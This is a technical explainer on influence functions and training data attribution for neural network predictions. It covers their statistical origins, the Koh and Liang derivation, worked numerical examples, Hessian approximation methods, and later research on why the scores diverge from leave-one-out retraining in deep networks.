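# Influence functions as explanations of neural network predictions

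## Loss, gradients and two ways to attribute a prediction

In machine learning, an influence function estimates how a model's prediction would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to see which observations an average or a fitted line depended on. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to neural networks and proposed it as a way to explain particular predictions. The method is a form of training data attribution, which scores training examples by their effect on a prediction. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes training data attribution as explanation grounded in data, in contrast to research that analyzes a network's inner workings.

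### What a classifier computes

Suppose a lender uses a classifier to sort loan applications into two classes, "repay" and "default". For each application, the classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If an applicant's logits are 2.0 for "repay" and 0.5 for "default", the probabilities are 82% and 18%. Adding 10 to both logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the logits (1.5 here). The probability of "repay" can therefore rise while its own logit stays the same, if the logit for "default" falls. This means that an explanation of a logit can differ from an explanation of a probability. *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on explanation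 methods by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), allows either as the target.

The loss measures how badly the model did on an example whose true label is known. For classifiers, it is commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true label. The loss is 0.20 if the applicant repaid and 1.70 if she defaulted.

The parameters, written $\theta$, are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Let the lender's model be very simple: the gap between the logits is 0.5 times the applicant's income (in tens of thousands) minus 1.0 times the number of missed payments. An income of 50,000 and one missed payment give 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. The multipliers 0.5 and −1.0 are the parameters. A large neural network has billions of them. Training looks for the values that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as low as possible:

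$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th training example, an input together with its label, and $L$ is the loss. The test input, whose prediction we want to explain, does not appear in this sum. The training examples affect its prediction only through $\theta$.

The gradient of a loss is the list of its rates of change, one for each parameter. An even smaller model illustrates this. It has one parameter, a single income that it predicts for five people, who earn 20, 30, 30, 40 and 80 thousand. The loss on each person is half the squared difference between the prediction and the true income, so each gradient has one entry, the prediction minus the true income. The average loss is lowest when the prediction is 40, the mean. The five gradients are then +20, +10, +10, 0 and −40. A negative entry means that a higher parameter would lower that person's loss. Training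 stops at 40 because the top earner's gradient exactly offsets the other four.

The lender's classifier is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Koh and Liang give the formula for its gradient, whose size is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong label. Examples that the model fits badly therefore have a stronger effect on the parameters. For an applicant with an 82% chance of repaying, the gradient is 0.18 times her features if she repays, and the factor rises to 0.82 if she defaults.

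How far the parameters move under such a push depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves. It has to be a matrix because, as the textbook chapter *Influential Instances* explains, the curvature depends on the direction. Suppose a logistic regression predicts a probability of 0.5 for each of its 100 training examples. If a yes-or-no feature is present in every example, the curvature for its parameter is 0.25. If only two examples have the feature, the curvature is 0.005. Changing the parameter in this second case doesn't affect the loss on the other 98 examples, so a single new example with the rare feature can shift it a long way. Koh and Liang speak of the "resistance" of the other training points. Their influence score multiplies the gradients of the training example and the test input, with the inverse of the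 Hessian between them.

### Which features, or which training examples?

Someone who asks why the lender's model gave this applicant 82% may want to know which entries on her form mattered, or which past borrowers led to that prediction. To answer the first question, an analyst holds the model fixed and varies the input, which gives a feature attribution. To answer the second, the analyst holds the input fixed and varies the training data, which changes the model. *Influential Instances* describes this second approach as treating the model as a function of its training data rather than as a given.

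Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the two kinds of attribution with a third, which scores internal components such as neurons. They argue that all three rely on the same few techniques. One of these is removal. An analyst can cover part of an image with a grey square, or delete a training example and retrain the model, and then see how the output changes. The second test is called leave-one-out retraining.

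The two kinds of attribution share techniques but explain different things. A feature attribution can show that the missed payment counted against the applicant, but not why the model subtracts 1.0 for a missed payment rather than 0.3, because the model learned that number from earlier borrowers. A list of those borrowers does not by itself show which of their traits connected them to the applicant.

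The two kinds of attribution also differ in how much computation they need. Changing a feature means running the model once more, while removing a training example means training the model again. *Influential Instances* gives the example of a model that takes a day to train on 1,000 examples, where leaving out each one in turn would take almost three years. Influence functions exist largely to avoid this retraining.

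### Reading a signed feature score

Feature attribution methods usually return one signed number per feature. The sign is always relative to a chosen target, which here is the logit gap in favour of "repay".

The *input gradient* is the rate at which the target changes with each feature. For the applicant, it is +0.5 for income and −1.0 for missed payments. These values are the same for every applicant because the model is linear. Nielsen and colleagues note that the early saliency maps, which display gradients over the pixels of an image, use absolute values and so omit the sign.

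*Gradient times input* multiplies each rate by the feature's value, which gives +2.5 for income and −1.0 for the missed payment. Income now has the larger attribution, although it had the smaller one under the plain gradient.

*Integrated gradients* compares the input with a baseline that the analyst picks. For each feature, it averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values. With a baseline of zero income and zero missed payments, the scores are again +2.5 for income and −1.0 for missed payments. With a baseline applicant who earns 60,000 and has missed no payments, they become −0.5 and −1.0. The income score changes sign although the applicant and the model are the same, so a negative score means only that the feature lowers the prediction relative to the baseline.

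Using a baseline helps where a network's output has levelled out. Nielsen and colleagues give the example of the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, even though $x$ produced the whole output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero attributes the full output of 1 to $x$.

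*LIME* switches off many combinations of input features, records the model's outputs and fits a small linear model to them. A feature's score is its coefficient in the linear model, which is positive if the feature's presence raises the output. *SHAP* scores each feature with the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in output when the feature joins each possible set of the other features. This average is usually approximated.

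According to Zhang and colleagues, all five methods amount to fitting a simple model near the input. They differ in what they count as near and how they measure the simple model's fit, which helps explain why two of them can disagree about the same prediction. Influence scores have to be read differently because they usually describe the effect on the test input's loss, so a positive score means that giving the training example more weight increases that loss.

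### Three things called influence

The oldest use of the word is statistical and involves no individual prediction at all. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what the abstract calls "essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional". An estimator viewed this way is a rule that takes in a whole distribution of data and returns a number. Yousef (2019), in *AUC*, spells out the recipe. Shift a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability onto a point $x$, take the change in the statistic $s$, divide it by $\varepsilon$, and let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero:

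$$IC(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0^+}\frac{s\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\delta_x\big)-s(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

$F$ is the original distribution and $\delta_x$ puts all its weight on $x$. For the mean $\mu$, the result is $x-\mu$. Among the five earners, the one earning 80 thousand has an influence of 40 thousand on the mean, and the one earning 40 thousand has none. This influence has no upper limit. If the top income were 800 thousand, the mean would rise from 40 thousand to 184 thousand, while the median would stay at 30 thousand. In robust statistics, the field Hampel was writing for, researchers look for estimators that behave more like the median.

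Others had come close to the same derivative through practical methods. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, recounts how Tukey realised in 1958 that leaving out one observation at a time measures what each observation contributes to a result. Tukey named this procedure the jackknife. Around 1970 he tried adding an observation instead. Adding a sixth person who earns 100 thousand to the five earners raises the mean from 40 to 50 thousand. Multiplying that increase by the new sample size of six gives 60 thousand, which is again $x-\mu$. In 1972 Jaeckel introduced the infinitesimal jackknife, which Yousef identifies with Hampel's derivative, taken on the sample because nobody knows the true distribution.

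Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, brought the question to fitted lines. Cook's measure is the distance that the estimated coefficients travel when one data point drops out, and an algebraic shortcut gives it from the full fit, without $n$ extra regressions. With $p$ coefficients it reads

$$D_i=\frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{V(\hat y_i)}{V(R_i)}$$

The first factor contains $t_i$, the point's residual (its distance from the fitted line) divided by that residual's standard error. The second is the variance of the predicted value divided by the variance of the residual, and it is large for points with unusual inputs. A point can therefore strongly affect the fit while lying close to the line. In Cook's example, which relates employment from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables, 1956 had the largest residual in standard-error units, but removing 1951 changed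 the coefficients the most. In neural networks, too, a training example with a correct label and a modest loss can rank high in influence.

In machine learning papers, influence usually means the influence of one training example on one test input, which is narrower than what Cook meant. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call this pointwise influence and write it as a function of the pair. Cook's distance has one value per data point, whereas pointwise influence gives each training example a separate score for each test input. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces the method to Hampel, while Koh and Liang trace it to Cook's work with Sanford Weisberg. Both are fair, since the modern score takes its infinitesimal change of weight from Hampel and its interest in removing single cases from Cook and Weisberg.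 A statement about this kind of influence must specify three things, which *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists as the behaviour being explained, the training entities that get the credit, and the measure that scores them.

"Influence" can also mean the influence of an input feature, which is the same as feature attribution. Zhang and colleagues use the word for both features and training examples, and Nielsen and colleagues list attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms in the literature. The sentence "Income had a strong influence on this decision" normally refers to the income on the applicant's own form, not to any past borrower or past borrower's income. Past borrowers' incomes are features inside training examples and need a separate score.

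### What the explanation is for

Koh and Liang hoped that explanations would help developers improve models, help scientists make discoveries, and give people reasons for actions that affect them. These groups need different training examples as explanations.

A developer who is debugging a model looks for errors in the training data, especially those that spoil many predictions. *Influential Instances* recommends checking the most influential examples first, and demonstrates this on a classifier that predicts the sex of penguins from body measurements. Retraining the classifier 222 times, leaving out a different one of its 222 training examples each time, showed that removing the most influential penguin shifted the predicted probability of "female" by 1.2 percentage points on average. A list of the ten most influential penguins would have been hard to learn from, so the chapter fits a small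 decision tree to the influence values. The tree picks out penguins with deep bills. The 2026 position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, also aimed at developers, calls explanation the distinctive utility of training data attribution, but argues that methods should be judged by whether they improve decisions about what to train large models on.

Suppose the lender requires 90% and turns the loan applicant down. A mislabelled record that lowers everyone's score is a fault the developer should know about, but it does not explain why she was refused and her neighbour was not. To contest the decision, she needs examples that affected her score more than other people's, such as earlier borrowers with one missed payment who defaulted, so that she can argue that they were not like her. Nielsen and colleagues read the European Union's data protection regulation as giving citizens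 a "right to explanation", but the passage they quote concerns a narrower right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Neither their reading nor the passage establishes whether a list of training examples would count as an explanation.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction needs to know how well the training data support it. Hammoudeh and Lowd put this first among their basic questions, asking whether a prediction is well supported or "just random". Strong dependence on a single training example is a warning sign, and *Influential Instances* treats it as grounds for distrust. The absence of a dominant example is weaker evidence that a prediction is well supported. If the lender's branch recorded the same wrong outcome for fifty borrowers, each might have a small score, and the prediction would look broadly supported.

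## What an influence score measures

An influence score estimates how much the applicant's 82% would change if the model were retrained without one past borrower (leave-one-out retraining). The estimate is based on how the 82% would change if that borrower counted very slightly more in training, because we can use calculus to find this from the existing model.

### From a change of weight to a change in loss

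In the average training loss, written $R(\theta)$ here, every example has a weight of $1/n$. Koh and Liang give one training example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and consider the parameters that training would then reach:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\left\{R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)\right\}$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new parameters satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

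The left-hand side stays at zero for every small $\epsilon$, so its rate of change with $\epsilon$ is zero too. At $\epsilon=0$ that rate has two parts. The extra weight brings in the gradient of $z$, and the shift in the parameters changes $\nabla R$ at a rate that depends on the Hessian $H$. The two parts must cancel:

$$H\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

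The parameters move in a direction that lowers the loss on $z$, and they move further where the training loss is flat. The test loss depends on $\epsilon$ only through the parameters, so the chain rule gives the influence score:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\frac{dL(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

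The score is the rate at which test loss changes as the weight on a training example $z$ increases. Removing $z$ takes away its whole weight, so $\epsilon=-1/n$ and the predicted change in test loss is the score times $-1/n$. A positive score means the example is harmful, and a negative score means it is helpful. Many later papers drop the minus sign. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as the estimated effect of leaving the example out, so a positive score means the example is helpful. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) uses the same sign convention.

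The training gradients sum to zero at the minimum, so by the formula, the scores of all the training examples also sum to zero for any test input. Even an excellent prediction therefore has harmful training examples, unless every score is zero.

The derivation requires three assumptions. The parameters must be exactly at the minimum, so that the gradient is zero. The loss must be twice differentiable, so that the Hessian exists. The loss must also be strictly convex, with upward curvature in every direction, so that the minimum is unique and the Hessian has an inverse. Linear and logistic regression usually meet these conditions, at least with a small penalty on large parameters, but neural networks usually violate them, as Sindlinger and colleagues note.

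### What each factor contributes

For logistic regression, Koh and Liang write the score out in full. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma$ for the function that turns a logit gap into a probability, it is

$$-\,y_{\text{test}}\,y\cdot\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^{\top}x_{\text{test}})\cdot\sigma(-y\,\theta^{\top}x)\cdot x_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}x$$

The two $\sigma$ terms are the probabilities that the model gives to the wrong label, first for the test input and then for the training example. Suppose two past borrowers gave the same answers on their forms as the applicant, so the model gives all three an 82% chance of repaying. One borrower repaid and the other defaulted. If the applicant's label is "repay", the two probabilities multiply to 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.03 for the borrower who repaid and 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.15 for the one who defaulted. Everything else in the formula is equal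 apart from the sign, so the defaulter's score is about four and a half times as large and marks that example as harmful rather than helpful.

High-loss training examples, many of them outliers, therefore tend to rank highest. The test input's probability is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes all the scores small when the model is confident and correct.

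The last factor measures how much the features of the two inputs overlap, weighted by the inverse Hessian. A shared feature counts more if changing its parameter has little effect on the loss on the other training examples. The common yes-or-no feature discussed earlier has a curvature of 0.25 and the rare one has a curvature of 0.005, so sharing the rare feature counts 50 times as much if each feature is treated separately.

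Koh and Liang checked that both parts were needed, using a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the training example's loss term, many images the model already fitted well received high scores although their true influence was close to zero. Without the inverse Hessian, some scores had the wrong sign.

*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) proves that for squared error and logistic loss, an example's influence on a prediction equals the prediction's sensitivity to that example's label times the residual, which is the gap between the label and the model's output. To first order, deleting an example therefore has the same effect as changing its label to whatever the model already predicts for it. A borrower whom the model fits perfectly has a score of zero, even if recording the opposite outcome for him would have changed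 the applicant's prediction a great deal. So a low score doesn't mean that mislabeling the borrower would have had little effect on the prediction.

### Three points and a line

We can check the estimate on a model small enough to retrain by hand. The model is $y=\theta x$, a line through the origin with slope $\theta$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$. The training examples are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0). The first two lie on a line of slope 1, and the third lowers the fitted slope to $\theta=5/14$, or about 0.36. The Hessian is the average of $x^2$, which is 14/3.

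The test point is (2, 2), so it happens to coincide with a training example. Its gradient is $(\theta x-y)x=-2.57$, and the gradient of (3, 0) is +3.21. The score of (3, 0) is therefore

$$-(-2.57)\times\tfrac{3}{14}\times 3.21=+1.77$$

The point is harmful, as one would expect. With three training examples, removal means multiplying the score by −1/3.

| Training example | Gradient | Score | Predicted change in test loss on removal | Change after retraining |
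|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.64 | −0.35 | +0.118 | +0.132 |
| (2, 2) | −2.57 | −1.42 | +0.472 | +0.793 |
| (3, 0) | +3.21 | +1.77 | −0.59 | −0.83 |

The estimates all have the right sign and are in the right order by size, but the estimate for (3, 0) is 29% too small, compared with 11% for (1, 1).

The score is correct as a rate. If (3, 0) gets an extra weight of 0.01, the formula predicts that the test loss will rise by 0.0177, and refitting gives a rise of 0.0175. The same rate is less accurate for predicting the effect of removing a third of the data.

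Geertsema and Geertsema's reading explains why the influence estimate understates the effect of removing (3, 0). The fitted line passes through 1.07 at $x=3$. Changing the point's label from 0 to 1.07 and refitting raises the slope from 0.36 to 0.59, exactly the slope that the influence estimate predicts for removal. But the new line passes through 1.76 at $x=3$, so the relabelled point still lowers the slope. Changing the label to 1.76 raises the slope again, by 9/14 of the first rise, and each further relabelling adds 9/14 of the previous rise. The slope converges to 1, the slope of the line fitted to the other two points alone.

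The fraction 9/14 is the leverage of (3, 0), meaning that when the point's label changes, the model's output at that input changes by 9/14 as much. Adding up the successive moves gives $1/(1-9/14)=2.8$, so the true shift in the slope is 2.8 times the estimate. The leverage of (1, 1) is only 1/14, and its true shift is 1.08 times the estimate. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that, for linear regression in general, the true change in the parameters equals the influence estimate divided by one minus the leverage. The estimate is too small because (3, 0) supplies 9 of the 14 units of curvature that resist a change in the slope, and the formula still includes those 9 units after the point is removed.

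The estimated change in test loss is off by less than the estimated change in slope because a second error partly cancels the first. The score is a linear extrapolation of the test loss, but the loss falls more slowly as the fitted line approaches the test point. Linear extrapolation with the true shift in slope would have given −1.65, twice the real change. For the training example (2, 2), both errors make the estimate too small. Removing that example moves the line further from the test point, where the loss gets steeper, and the estimate misses 40% of the change. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives both error terms for a regression tested on one of its own training examples, and both grow with leverage.

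### When leverage matters in practice

Leverage averages the number of parameters divided by the number of training examples, so it is usually small when examples far outnumber parameters. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) accordingly says that the estimate should be accurate when a single example is removed from a large training set.

However, average results can hide exceptions. Hu and colleagues construct a regression in which the example with the highest influence estimate is not the one whose removal changes the prediction most. That example is a high-leverage point whose effect the formula understates. For someone who wants the single most important training example as an explanation, this error is more serious than a uniform error in scale.

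The error also grows when a model has many parameters. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from logistic regressions on images, emails and sound recordings, and compared the predicted effects with the results of retraining. The influence estimates were typically too small. One dataset, of dogs and fish, had 2,048 features for 1,800 images. The estimates became accurate when examples far outnumbered features or when a strong penalty kept the parameters small. In another test, they added a mislabelled picture of a car to the training set and estimated how much removing it would change the prediction for the same picture. These influence estimates also tended to be too small.

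They correct for this by dividing each estimate by one minus the leverage, which adds little computation in models of this kind. A more thorough correction is a Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the remaining data instead of the full data. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) point out in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that a Newton step is exact when the loss is quadratic, as in the three-point example, but needs a new inverse for every removal. Influence functions use the same Hessian for all removals.

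### Computing the inverse without the matrix

Inverting the Hessian even once is impractical for a large model. For $p$ parameters, the matrix has $p^2$ entries, so a million parameters would mean a trillion entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang compute only the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$, a list of $p$ numbers, without forming the Hessian or its inverse. They compute this list once for each test input and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example.

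Finding the list relies on being able to multiply the Hessian by a known vector quickly. The product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along that vector, and for one training example it takes about as long to compute as the gradient itself. Two methods use such products to compute the Hessian's inverse.

*Conjugate gradients* turns the inversion into a minimisation. The vector $t$ that minimises $\tfrac12 t^{\top}Ht-v^{\top}t$ is $H^{-1}v$, and the algorithm approaches it with one Hessian product per step. It needs $p$ steps for the exact answer, but far fewer often give a good approximation. Each step passes through the whole training set, which makes the method slow on large datasets.

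*Stochastic estimation* uses a series. For a number $a$ between 0 and 1,

$$\frac1a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots$$

and the same holds for a Hessian once the loss has been scaled down far enough. Dividing the losses in the three-point example by 9 gives a Hessian of 0.52, whose inverse is 1.93. The running totals of the series are 1, 1.48, 1.71 and 1.82. For a real model, Koh and Liang start from $r_0=v$ and repeat

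$$r_j=v+\left(I-\nabla^2L(z_{s_j},\hat\theta)\right)r_{j-1}$$

where $z_{s_j}$ is a training example drawn at random. Its Hessian stands in for the average over all examples, so a step costs no more on a large dataset than on a small one. The random draws add noise, which averaging over several runs reduces.

The series converges slowly in directions where the loss is flat. With a curvature of 0.25 it comes within 1% of the inverse after about 16 terms, but with a curvature of 0.005 it needs more than 900. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that neural networks can require thousands of iterations. Stopping early has the same effect as adding more resistance. The effect is strongest in the flat directions, which the paper's experiments found to be essential for good estimates.

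A newer method, EK-FAC, avoids the iterations. It approximates the curvature of each layer by a product of two much smaller matrices, which a computer can invert directly. This introduces an error that more computation cannot remove. Wang and colleagues use EK-FAC to even out the curvature first and then run the series, which takes hundreds of iterations. In many of their settings, the scores had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the outcomes of actual retraining. On a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, averaging over several trained models raised the correlation to 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC alone. A better inverse can thus improve the scores considerably, but much of the retraining outcome remains unexplained.

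Storing the training gradients is a further obstacle in large language models. Heo, Rosser and Kim calculate in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) that one example's gradient takes up 16 gigabytes in a model with 8 billion parameters. They keep a compressed version, mostly single bits that record only signs, and reuse it for later questions about the same model. On models of up to 32 billion parameters, storing less than 16 kilobytes per example gave results competitive with methods that stored over 100 times as much. At that size, they judged the results against uncompressed EK-FAC scores. They compared the scores with retraining only on GPT-2, which is much smaller.

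### The first checks against retraining

Koh and Liang began with a favourable case, a logistic regression that sorts the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset into ten classes. It had 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest scores in absolute value, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. Stochastic estimation was also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 draws, fewer draws in total than training images. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

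Koh and Liang next relaxed the assumption that the loss is twice differentiable. They used a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss falls in a straight line as an example moves to the correct side of the boundary, then has a kink at a certain margin and is zero beyond it. On the sloped part the second derivative is zero, so the Hessian contains no information about how close an example is to the kink. The scores greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. When Koh and Liang computed the scores from a slightly smoothed version of the loss, without changing the trained model, the correlation with the effects measured by retraining was 0.95.

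The hardest check used a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the MNIST images. The network had not converged after 500,000 iterations, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was also not positive definite, so Koh and Liang added a small constant (0.01) to its diagonal, called damping, to make it invertible. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

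A correlation of 0.86 is a good result for a model that breaks the assumptions, but it would be the same if every prediction were half as large. Koh and Liang also retrained from the existing parameters, for 30,000 steps after removing an image, so the check doesn't show what a network trained from scratch without that image would have predicted.

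## What the score means in a trained neural network

When researchers later retrained neural networks from scratch, they found little or no correlation between the scores and the effect of removing a single example. The scores still estimate a well-defined change to the model, but not the one in the derivation.

### Where the derivation breaks down

The derivation assumed a single minimum. Networks often have more parameters than training examples, and then many parameter settings reach the same lowest loss. Which one training finds depends on where it starts. Suppose only one past borrower has a foreign address, and training has moved the parameter for that feature from 0 to −2. Without him, no example affects the parameter, so it stays at 0 if the lender trains again from scratch and at −2 if the lender continues from the finished model. Both models fit the remaining data equally well,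 but if the applicant with the 82% chance had a foreign address, the first model would still give 82% and the second would give 38%.

The derivation also needs the Hessian to have an inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that at the parameters where training usually ends, the loss is flat or curves downward in some directions. Damping helps only if it outweighs the downward curvature. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found a curvature of about −5 in an image network where the damping was around 0.0001. Researchers therefore often replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the usual losses, this matrix has no negative curvature, so any positive damping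 gives it an inverse.

Finally, developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Take the model that predicts one income for five people who earn 20, 30, 30, 40 and 80 thousand, and suppose training stops when the prediction is 36 rather than 40. Retraining to the minimum without the top earner lowers the prediction by 6, to 30. Training to the minimum on all five people would have raised it by 4, to 40. The fall of 6 therefore combines a fall of 10 from the removal with a rise of 4 from the extra training.

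### From retraining to the score in five steps

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) starts from leave-one-out retraining and changes one thing at a time until it reaches the score that people compute in practice. Each change adds a separate mismatch between the score and the result of retraining.

- The *warm-start gap* comes from starting at the finished model instead of at the original random parameters, as with the foreign address.
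- The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters.
- The *non-convergence gap* comes from treating the finished model as if training had ended at a minimum.
- The *linearization error* comes from extending a rate of change in a straight line, as in the three-point example.
- The *solver error* comes from computing the inverse only approximately.

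Bae and colleagues call the last two errors because they are failures to compute the intended quantity. The other three change which quantity is intended. If we accept those three changes, what remains is the exact solution of a different problem, which they name the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)\;-\;\epsilon L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

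Here $\theta^s$ is the final trained parameters, $f$ is the network's outputs and $\lambda$ is the damping. $\epsilon$ is now the amount subtracted from the weight of example $z$, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon=1/n$. The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data, the second rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$.

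The Bregman divergence $D_i$ is the gap between the loss at the new outputs $y$ and a straight-line extension of the loss from the old outputs $y^s$:

$$D_i(y,y^s)=L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s)$$

When the loss is half the squared error, the divergence is half the squared distance between the old and new outputs. For the usual classification loss, it measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. In both cases the true labels cancel out, so minimising the divergence is the same as training on the model's own predictions as labels. The finished model already fits those labels as well as possible, which removes the effect of training for longer.

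In the income model that stopped at 36, the PBRF without damping minimises $\tfrac12(\theta-36)^2-\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac12(\theta-80)^2$ when the top earner is removed. The minimum is at 25, a fall of 11. The influence estimate is a fall of 8.8, and the difference is due only to linearization. With a damping of 0.25, the PBRF falls by 8.4, so the choice of damping changes the quantity itself as well as how easy it is to compute.

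### How well the scores match each target

Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, for each of several models. For regularised logistic regression, all five mismatches were close to zero. For a small transformer language model, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence steps moved the network's outputs on the training data by 58, 31 and 62, compared with 5 for linearization and 3 for the solver. The linearization and solver errors were far smaller still in most of the other networks.

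They also compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual ones. For four convolutional networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits, the correlations were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from finished parameters | PBRF | PBRF, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
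| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The figures for retraining are imprecise because they come from only 20 removals per network. Random examples also tend to have tiny effects, which are harder to predict than those of the 100 most influential images that Koh and Liang removed. The match with the PBRF is much closer, but the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52, and a list of the most important training examples depends on getting the order right.

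Another test supports the idea that extra training hides the effect of removal. Bae and colleagues continued training twice, once with the full data and once without the example, and took the difference between the results. In the income model, this would give the fall of 10. Across four datasets, the correlation between this difference and the influence estimates was 0.52 to 0.92, up from 0.05 to 0.44 in the earlier comparison.

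They argue that most uses of influence functions don't need exact retraining. As evidence, they gave random labels to 10% of the training images and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% contained over 80% of the mislabelled images. This is good evidence that the scores are useful for debugging, but it does not test whether they explain a prediction about some other input.

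*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF as its target for large language models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as a remedy for the original formula's poor performance in practice. However, the PBRF changes what the explanation means, because it describes a model that has trained on a borrower's data and then partly unlearns it while keeping its other predictions. It cannot capture the different features that a model never trained on that data might have learned early on.

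### Five assumptions and a time limit

Schioppa and colleagues went through the assumptions behind influence functions to see which of them a better method could do without.

The influence function formula does not require convexity. If the Hessian is invertible at the point where training has settled, then slightly reweighting the data produces a new settled point nearby, and the usual formula gives the direction to it. The Hessian is often not invertible, but one can hold the parameters fixed in the flat directions and apply the formula in the remaining ones.

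The third assumption is that *the path of training doesn't matter*. Retraining may never reach a nearby settled point, even if one exists. TracIn takes the path into account by adding up products of gradients from several saved stages of training, but it relies on a fourth assumption, that *the effects of separate training steps add up*. This ignores that a change at one step alters the parameters at which every later step begins. Schioppa and colleagues derived the term for this effect that TracIn leaves out.

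The fifth assumption has no such repair. It holds that *a small reweighting causes a proportionally small change in the parameters*. For training with learning rates $\eta_s$ over $T$ steps, Schioppa and colleagues proved the bound

$$\|\theta_{\epsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\|\le C\epsilon\sum_{s<T}\eta_s\Big(1+e^{2A\sum_{s<T}\eta_s}\Big)$$

where $A$ and $C$ are constants that depend on the losses. The exponential allows two training runs that differ by one slightly reweighted example to drift far apart. An upper bound could be needlessly pessimistic, so they measured the drift in BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and in a ResNet image classifier. The parameters did diverge exponentially, even though both runs used the same order of data and the same random numbers.

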